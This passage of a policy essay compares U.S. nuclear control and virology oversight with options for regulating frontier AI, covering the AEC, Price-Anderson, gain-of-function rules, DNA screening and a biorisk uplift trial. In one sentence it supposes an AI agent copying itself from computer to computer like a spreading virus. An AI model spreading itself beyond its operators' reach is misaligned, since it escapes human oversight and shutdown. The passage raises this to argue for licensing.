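The United States has used both state control and state oversight for nuclear technology. From 1946 to 1954 the government owned almost everything to do with it. Since then it has let private companies run power stations under licence but has kept the weapons. Both sides of the AI dispute appeal to this history. Thompson starts from nuclear weapons to argue that no state would let a company hold such power. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel, who thinks AI is more like industrialisation, quotes Anthropic as saying that the most advanced models may need rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance than those for software.

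### From state monopoly to private licences

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a near-monopoly to a new, five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Moving or selling more than a trivial amount of mined uranium required a licence. Hospitals and researchers could borrow fissile material, but never enough for a weapon. Congress also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making bombs or fissile material, and compensated the owners.

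All information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power counted as "restricted data" unless the commission decided that it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty, and the FBI had to investigate everyone who wanted access.

The government owned the weapons plants, but contractors ran them. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and General Electric took over in 1946. The University of California managed Los Alamos from 1943. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the bombs, from 1949. The commission's contractors had to accept frequent inspections and follow its safety rules. But even when state control was strictest, most of the experts worked for contractors,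 not the government.

The U.S. government let private companies into nuclear power mainly because it feared falling behind. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that forecasts in the early 1950s showed no urgent need for atomic electricity, but officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. One commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own reactors, but the government still owned the fuel until Congress dropped that requirement ten years later. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Some Democrats wanted the government to build reactors itself, but their 1956 bill for it to build six narrowly failed.

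Companies were slow to invest because one accident could ruin them. Insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a reactor in Illinois unless the government provided more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped a company's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily. A 1957 government study put the property damage from the worst imaginable accident at $7 billion, of which $560 million would have covered 8%. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but victims had no right to it.

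The cap guaranteed victims some compensation and gave companies less reason to fear a very large accident. Later amendments moved most of the cost to the industry. If any American reactor now has a serious accident, the owner of every other reactor may have to contribute more than $150 million, and the pool totals about $16 billion.

### Promoter and regulator in one agency

The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. Within two years it was clear that these jobs conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, a fast breeder, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's own panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. Before the AEC had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman,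 Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. The AEC

refused the governor of Michigan's request for the experts' report.

The reactor later suffered a partial meltdown. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, point out that only two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies melted and no radiation escaped, so the popular claim that the country almost lost Detroit was false. Even so, the commission had taken the risk without the evidence its experts wanted.

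The AEC also had reasons to hide bad results. In late 1970 and early 1971 it tested a small model of the emergency cooling system that was supposed to prevent a meltdown. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the model core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only a warning. But the commission tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It was under pressure to license reactors faster and was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder reactor. It had already diverted money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder programme.

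Congress finally split the agency with a law of October 1974, and the successor agencies started in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over promotion and weapons. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential inquiry complained that some senior NRC staff still thought like promoters.

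A state-led AI project would recreate the AEC's problem, and its officials could also classify a worrying test result. A separate regulator would help only if it could stop the project. The AEC's safety staff could rarely overrule the people who wanted reactors built.

### Why there are no private bombs

Nobody outside a government has ever built a nuclear weapon. This is the best result that supporters of state control can claim, and the budget of the Manhattan Project suggests that it is because the material is so expensive to make. The wartime programme cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $34 billion at 2026 prices. According to *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz, 1998), 84% of this went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium, and 4% went to Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs.

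An experiment in the 1960s showed that keeping bomb designs secret gave little protection. The government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in under three years. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had pieced together without classified documents. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A terrorist with either design would still have lacked the fissile material to build a bomb.

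State ownership is harder to credit for the absence of private bombs, because American companies have been able to own fissile material since 1964. Most of it is power-station fuel, which is not enriched enough for a weapon, but some companies handle stronger material. BWXT, a listed company, makes reactor fuel for Navy ships from bomb-grade uranium, with armed guards and an NRC licence. State ownership also doesn't guarantee good security. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences of a federal weapons plant at Oak Ridge and reached the building where the government stores its bomb-grade uranium.

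Nuclear weapons have also spread between countries more slowly than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Secrecy didn't delay the Soviet Union, America's main rival, for long, though. With the help of spies, it tested its first bomb in 1949. The 1946 Act even stopped the United States from sharing information with Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs. Britain then started its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952.

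Several later measures probably did more to slow the spread. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors, who measure the fissile material at each site and check whether any is missing. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. These measures sometimes failed. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from his employer in the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

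### What the state did in secret

Hanford made most of the plutonium in the American arsenal and polluted the surrounding area. Its 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste, and more than 60 have probably leaked. In 2022 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the clean-up would cost between $300 billion and $640 billion. The lower figure is almost nine times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

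Some of the contamination was deliberate. In December 1949 Hanford released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment that officials hoped would help them detect Soviet plutonium plants. They didn't tell the people who lived downwind, who learned of it in 1986. The damage to their health is uncertain. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study (2002) examined about 3,400 people who had been young children near the plant in the 1940s and 1950s, and found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. But for nearly 40 years, secrecy kept the residents from protecting themselves or asking for such a study.

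The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (*Final Report*, 1995) found that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used doses that were probably too small to cause harm. But between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it. With one possible exception, they didn't tell the patients that this was an experiment and wouldn't benefit them. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff not to release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", reasons unrelated to keeping bombs from an enemy.

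The Soviet Union hid a much larger accident. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling system failed at the Mayak plutonium plant, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The explosion released about 20 million curies, of which about 2 million drifted over the surrounding countryside. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out over the next two years, many of whom had spent months on contaminated land. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in 1976, and some Western experts refused to believe him. Documents released the next year showed that the CIA had known of reports about it for well over a decade. The Soviet government admitted the accident only in 1989.

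State-held weapons have also come close to causing disaster. The US Department of Defense has listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident eight years later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

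Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, describes a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan argues that military organisations learned less from such incidents than they should have, partly because the people involved had reasons to play them down.

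No American bomb has caused a nuclear explosion by accident, and some of that is due to good engineering. But the people who ran these programmes faced few of the pressures that make a private company admit a mistake. In the 1920s the US Radium Corporation also misled its workers, who became fatally ill from painting watch dials with radioactive paint. Five of the women sued and won a settlement in 1928. People who blamed their cancers on fallout from government bomb tests in Nevada won in a trial court in 1984, but three years later an appeals court ruled that the law protected the government from such claims.

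At Three Mile Island, by contrast, a private company ran the reactor and a public agency licensed it. About half the core melted in the accident there, but the containment building held, and Walker and Wellock report that less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Hanford's secret experiment had deliberately released about 400 times as much. Within days of the accident at Three Mile Island, the president toured the plant, and new rules on training and inspection followed. The Soviet state owned and ran Chernobyl, which had no containment building, and in 1986 its reactor contaminated much of Europe.

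The comparison is a little unfair to the state, because Hanford made weapons in a hurry with 1940s technology, while Three Mile Island was a new power station. Private ownership also failed badly in Japan, where a 2012 parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. Openness and an independent regulator probably explain more of these differences than ownership does, but a state that owns a technology and considers it a military secret has the least reason to provide either.

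### Did licensing choke nuclear power?

Many people think the United States kept civilian nuclear power safe with rules that made new reactors too expensive to build. President Trump took this view in a May 2025 executive order, in which he accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to rewrite its rules. If they are right, an AI regulator could do similar damage, including causing deaths. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal. Building more reactors would have prevented more deaths.

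Licensing became slower. According to Walker and Wellock, the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970, but Longstreth and colleagues give 37 months for 1970. A 1971 court ruling required the AEC to conduct full environmental reviews, which added about two years to pending decisions. Rules also changed while companies were building. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, while the second took about 13 years, from 1974 to 1987.

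The companies caused some of the delay themselves. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse competed for orders by selling complete plants at fixed prices, and they lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Orders rose from four reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Designs grew to 1,000 megawatts when the industry had experience only with reactors of 200 megawatts or less. Experts were no longer sure that a containment building would survive a meltdown in the larger reactors, so each plant was harder to review. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%.

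Other evidence suggests that regulation was only one of several causes of the decline. Utilities placed their last orders in 1978, before Three Mile Island. The NRC granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that costs such as supervising labour accounted for over half the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. But some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

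The industry's attempted revival in the 2000s is easier to judge. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but a recession reduced demand for electricity and shale gas made electricity cheap. Two of the reactors were built, at Vogtle in Georgia. The company applied for a licence in March 2008, received it four years later, and opened the reactors in 2023 and 2024, so most of the delay came after the regulator had approved the project.

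The way a regulator works also matters. American reactors ran at a little over 60% of their capacity in the 1980s and at over 90% by 2000. That year the NRC replaced much of its subjective inspection with a system that ranks problems by how dangerous they are. Both the industry and a former director of a safety watchdog praised the change. The utilities had also improved their own methods, so the NRC wasn't solely responsible for the gain, but strict oversight clearly didn't prevent it.

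Political pressure could now push the NRC too far the other way. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors and faster licensing, warn that sweeping changes could make the industry lose the public trust it has regained. An AI agency whose members served at the president's pleasure could face the same pressure, and companies would not know whether its approval would survive the next election.

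### Is AI like nuclear technology?

The table compares the two technologies on the features that affect how easily a state can control them.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Copying a trained model costs almost nothing |
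| Share of civilian use | Large, but power stations use much weaker fuel than bombs | Nearly all use is civilian, and the same model can help an accountant or an attacker |
| Who holds the expertise | In 1946, mostly scientists and engineers on government contracts | Mostly employees of private companies |
| Who pays | Taxpayers for weapons, and utilities with public help for power stations | Mostly investors and customers |
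| How visible a violation is | Bomb tests, large plants and missing material leave evidence | Large data centres are easy to find, but a copied model or a small training run may leave no trace |

The chokepoint for AI is in one respect narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Uranium ore is common and several countries can enrich it, whereas only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But control over chips weakens quickly. International inspectors have treated eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb for decades, while the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI falls every year as methods improve. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites a reported cost of less than $6 million to train R1, a capable model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and the purchase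 of the chips, but many companies and every large government could afford even a total many times higher.

The biggest difference between plutonium and an AI model is that the model can be copied. If a thief takes plutonium, an inspector can find that some is missing, and the thief can make only a limited number of bombs with it, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they count kilograms of plutonium, and a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

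Grogan argues that open-weight models suit governments, because a state that holds the weights can use them however it likes and no company can cut it off. Open weights address the military's worry about depending on Anthropic, but they don't help a government keep the same ability from terrorists or a rival state, which was the main purpose of nuclear control.

Nuclear regulators also have a physical measure that separates ordinary uses from dangerous ones. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb normally uses about 90%. Enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%, but inspectors can at least measure how enriched a sample is. An AI model that finds software flaws for an owner to repair can also find them for a thief to exploit, and inspectors can't tell from its weights how it will be used.

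The cost of state ownership has also changed. By 1946 the government had already paid for the plants and employed the scientists through its contractors, so Congress had little to buy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects that year, about 21 times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project, though not all of it is for AI. Stine (2009), written for the Congressional Research Service, put the Manhattan Project's most expensive year at about 0.4% of the American economy, while $725 billion is more than 2%. A government that took over this work would have to find that money every year, or persuade investors to keep paying for something they no longer controlled.

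### What carries over to AI

Of the methods used to control nuclear technology, control of inputs applies best to AI. Governments could register large stocks of advanced chips, license the biggest training runs and inspect data centres, much as they already do with fissile material. They would have to do this before or during training, as Barnett argues. They would also have to lower the permitted number of chips regularly, or a dangerous training run would soon fit under the limit.

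On-site inspection also applies to AI. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, while the owners kept their property. Separating promotion from safety regulation applies too, though the United States took 20 years to do this for nuclear power. The shared accident pool, like the oil industry's fund, could also work for AI, but there is no obvious reason to copy the cap on liability. Congress offered the cap because companies were reluctant to build reactors, and investors have not needed such encouragement to fund AI.

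The nuclear policy of secrecy by default would work badly for AI. Guarding a model's weights makes sense because they are more like plutonium than a bomb design. But a government that classified all AI research would hide safety problems from the outside scientists most likely to find them, and the AEC's memo on human experiments suggests that it would hide the embarrassing problems first.

The time governments had to act may be the hardest part of nuclear control to reproduce. They agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima, and by then only five countries had tested a nuclear bomb. A treaty on chips that took a quarter as long might come too late to control models as capable as today's best, even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites.

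## What the oversight of virology shows

The United States controls virus research less tightly than plutonium, even though a dangerous virus can kill as many people as a bomb. Federal law regulates anyone who keeps certain listed agents, such as anthrax. For most other risky research, the government relies on conditions attached to its grants, and a laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore them.

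### Rules that come with the money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, first issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976. An institution that accepts NIH money must have a committee that oversees such work, and must report serious accidents. NIH (2026) calls the guidelines "a term and condition of award", so an institution that breaks them may lose its grants but hasn't broken a law. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposed to extend the guidelines to all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens. The new rules would still apply only to institutions with NIH support.

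In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, bought plague bacteria from a commercial supplier by pretending to run a laboratory. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress responded the next year by regulating the transfer of dangerous biological agents, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it regulated possession too. The Federal Select Agent Program now covers roughly 60 agents and toxins. Any laboratory that holds them, public or private, must register and accept inspections, and the FBI vets everyone with access.

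The table shows how federal rules differ for laboratories with and without federal money in late 2026.

| Activity | With federal life-science money | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a listed agent | Registration, inspection and vetting | The same |
| Making an unlisted virus more dangerous | No federal money for the work, and a duty to report it if someone else pays | No federal approval needed |
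| Buying synthetic DNA | Certified suppliers only, once the new policy is in force | Any supplier |

Federal law also forbids anyone from developing biological weapons, but a scientist who makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it isn't making a weapon.

The gap matters even at universities that receive a lot of federal money. In 2022 Boston University scientists made a hybrid of two Covid strains. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and so didn't need NIH's approval, and NIH officials learned of the work from the news. Boston's health commission had approved it under the city's own rules, but many places have no such rules. In December 2022 a code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens. Homeland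 Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* criticizes the country's reliance on such chance discoveries.

### From bird flu to the 2024 policy

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. A federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details because it feared someone might repeat the work to cause a pandemic. Supporters of publication answered that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in birds.

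The American board could only advise. The US government hadn't classified the research, and by the time officials objected, other scientists already knew the main results. The Dutch government had more legal power because it treated Fouchier's paper as an export that needed a licence, but it granted the licence. The American board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals had published both papers by June 2012.

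The dispute led to a policy in March 2012 that required federal agencies to check their projects for seven kinds of worrying experiments on 15 pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty.

The next change followed accidents in the government's own laboratories. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Within weeks, a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for experiments, known as gain-of-function research, that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

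The pause ended in December 2017, when a new framework required the health department to review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. The reviewers saw only what the funders sent them, and had considered three projects by early 2023. Funders had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would produce an enhanced pathogen of pandemic potential, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework didn't specify how likely that had to be.

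Covid-19 then turned an argument among specialists into a partisan one. NIH had helped pay for bat coronavirus research at a state institute in Wuhan, through an American non-profit. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal, and American intelligence agencies disagree. In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the earlier reviews into one policy with a wider scope, and gave institutions a year to prepare.

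### The 2025 order and its missed deadlines

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

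The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. A single review body must examine borderline proposals. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists certify that the rules don't apply to their work. A scientist who unexpectedly produces something forbidden must stop and report it within 24 hours. Otherwise, the institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

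The new policy defines danger by what an experiment might produce instead of by a list of agents. This covers viruses that no list mentions, but it makes it harder to tell which experiments fall under the policy. ASM, a society of microbiologists, thinks the policy covers too much and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects on hold until the agency wrote its own detailed rules, which were due in mid-November 2026. Neither side can know what those projects would have found, though some may have been reckless and others may have led to vaccines.

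Trump's order also gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal money, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to carry it out. That deadline passed in November 2025. The following July, the government conceded that a complete ban would need a new law and said that a working group would explore the question. The government only encourages private laboratories to follow the federal rules, but warns that those that don't may find it harder to win federal grants later.

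### Who may buy synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order offer another way to control biological risk, since even a private laboratory usually has to buy from them. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations then developed software to screen orders. Screening, which was voluntary for years, means checking whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

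The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) directed federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen DNA orders. Trump's 2025 executive order required a new version within 90 days. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and won't be fully in force until October 2027 (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). In the meantime, companies had to plan without clear instructions. From 13 October 2026, they were supposed to flag dangerous sequences by function as well as by resemblance to known threats. Eleven days before that deadline, the promised guidance still hadn't appeared (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

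The November policy is stricter than the old framework in several ways. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has verified, and must keep records for at least eight years. New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that verified software has approved. But privately funded buyers may still use suppliers that don't follow these rules.

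Many suppliers want Congress to require screening of orders. Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that his company screens its orders but may lose a sale to a competitor that doesn't. The danger from the competitor's unscreened orders is an externality. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would make screening compulsory. It and a similar House bill were still pending in mid-November.

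Stigler would have noticed that a law requiring screening would benefit companies that already screen by raising their rivals' costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks of such laws. The danger seems modest here because a non-profit, SecureDNA, offers free screening, so a small company could comply cheaply. Even Franz (2026), a writer at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, supports universal screening in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Hopkins also suggests that if foreign suppliers had to screen to sell to Americans, much of the world might adopt screening without a treaty.

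### Germ weapons and the states that made them

The worst known abuses of microbiology have come from governments. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has never had inspectors to check that members comply. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, officially a network of civilian drug and vaccine institutes. Tens of thousands of people worked there and in related military laboratories on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

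An army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax into the city in April 1979, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. As late as 1988, Soviet doctors repeated the story to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

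Two kinds of evidence confirmed his account. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the spores, not eaten them. An American-led team interviewed survivors and families about where each victim had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that it is still hard to prove who caused an outbreak.

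In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, and 32,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher with a security clearance at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

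The case against Ivins relied partly on genetic tests that matched the anthrax in the letters to a flask he controlled. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found the match consistent with the FBI's account, but said that science alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. The spores might, for example, have come from another source with the same mutations. The committee didn't assess the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, and the FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone. The anthrax probably came from an army laboratory, but no court has tested that claim.

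Private groups have also tried to use germs as weapons. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop but harmed nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. States have had far more success. A government that took over AI to keep it from terrorists would need stronger safeguards against its own secret programmes than the Soviet Union's neighbours had against the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

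### What has oversight achieved?

Smallpox is the best example of successful state control. Janet Parker, the last person to die of it, caught it in 1978 at a British medical school that kept the virus. Governments then persuaded dozens of laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two official stocks remained, one American and one Soviet. The World Health Organization inspects both, and neither is known to have caused a case since. But the Soviet Union was secretly turning smallpox into a weapon while it held its official stock, and vials of the virus lay uncounted for decades at the US National Institutes of Health.

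The effect of the American rules is harder to judge. Laboratories in the Select Agent Program reported roughly 200 possible releases a year in the late 2010s, mostly incidents that might have exposed a worker. A rise in such reports could mean that laboratories have become more careless or that they are reporting incidents more honestly. Any attacks prevented because a supplier refused an order go unreported.

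Disasters are also too rare to be a good measure of whether oversight works. Suppose a catastrophic escape would occur once every 50 years on average without oversight, and once every 100 years with it. The chance of getting through 20 years without one would be about 67% without oversight and 82% with it. Twenty years without a catastrophic escape would therefore be weak evidence that the rules worked, even if they had halved the risk.

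Individual accidents can show which arrangements are bad. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright site in southern England, where a publicly funded institute and a private vaccine company shared leaking drains. Both knew the drains were in poor condition. Britain's agriculture ministry regulated the site and was also a major customer of the institute, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors. After the outbreak, the government gave the job of regulating the site to its general workplace-safety regulator.

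### Small teams, published secrets and things that spread

A virology experiment may need only a few scientists and an ordinary research grant, so laboratories doing risky work are harder to find than the data centres that train frontier AI. But small teams that alter open-weight models are about as hard to control as biologists.

Both fields also have information hazards, meaning true information that helps people cause harm. The bird flu papers show that a government can do little about such a hazard at the last moment. As with open-weight models, nobody could recall the results once other scientists had seen them. But outside scientists needed the flu results to watch for a pandemic, just as outside researchers need access to AI models to find their flaws. Review before the work begins, which for AI would mean before training, avoids some of this conflict between secrecy and access because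 there is not yet a result to hide.

A virus also keeps doing harm after the person who released it has stopped acting. An AI agent that copied itself from one computer to another could do the same, though it would need hardware that somebody owns and could switch off. Harm that spreads by itself strengthens the case for licensing.

The virology rules would transfer badly to AI in one respect. Universities obey NIH because they depend on its money, but frontier AI companies don't depend on federal research grants. Anthropic's share sale in November raised much more than NIH's annual spending of a little under $50 billion. The government can refuse to buy from an AI company, but it can't withhold the money that pays for most of the company's research. It would need something closer to the Select Agent Program, which applies to everyone by law and doesn't require the government to own any laboratory.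 Lawmakers would also have to define dangerous abilities carefully, since a list of particular models would be out of date within months.

### Has AI made biological attacks easier?

The best experiment on this question, published in early 2026, found little effect. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only ordinary internet resources. AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but few people in either group completed the work, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

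One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people can't learn from text. If so, better models might not help novices much. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, analysed the participants' exchanges with the models and found that the AI often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That part of the problem should shrink as models become more accurate.

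Experts may already gain more from AI than novices do. In August 2026 *Science* published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and may lead to new treatments. The July 2026 policy on virus research doesn't generally forbid such designs if they stay on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the field instead.

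The developers now rate the danger higher than the trial would suggest. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment is consistent with the trial, which tested older models on novices.

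Anthropic made both judgments about its own product, and an outside tester would have trouble checking them in time. By the time the trial's results appeared, companies had released better models than the ones it tested. The reviews in the American AI Security Act would probably be too short for such a trial, so officials would have to rely on written tests and expert opinion, which are poor guides to what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

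## When competition rewards safety and when it punishes it

Anthropic itself judged the dangers of Mythos 5. Whether anyone should trust a private company to do that depends partly on how much a wrong judgment would hurt the company. Competition can increase that harm because customers who have been let down can go to a rival, which makes companies careful, but it also makes them hurry because customers can leave if they get tired of waiting.

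### Safety that customers notice

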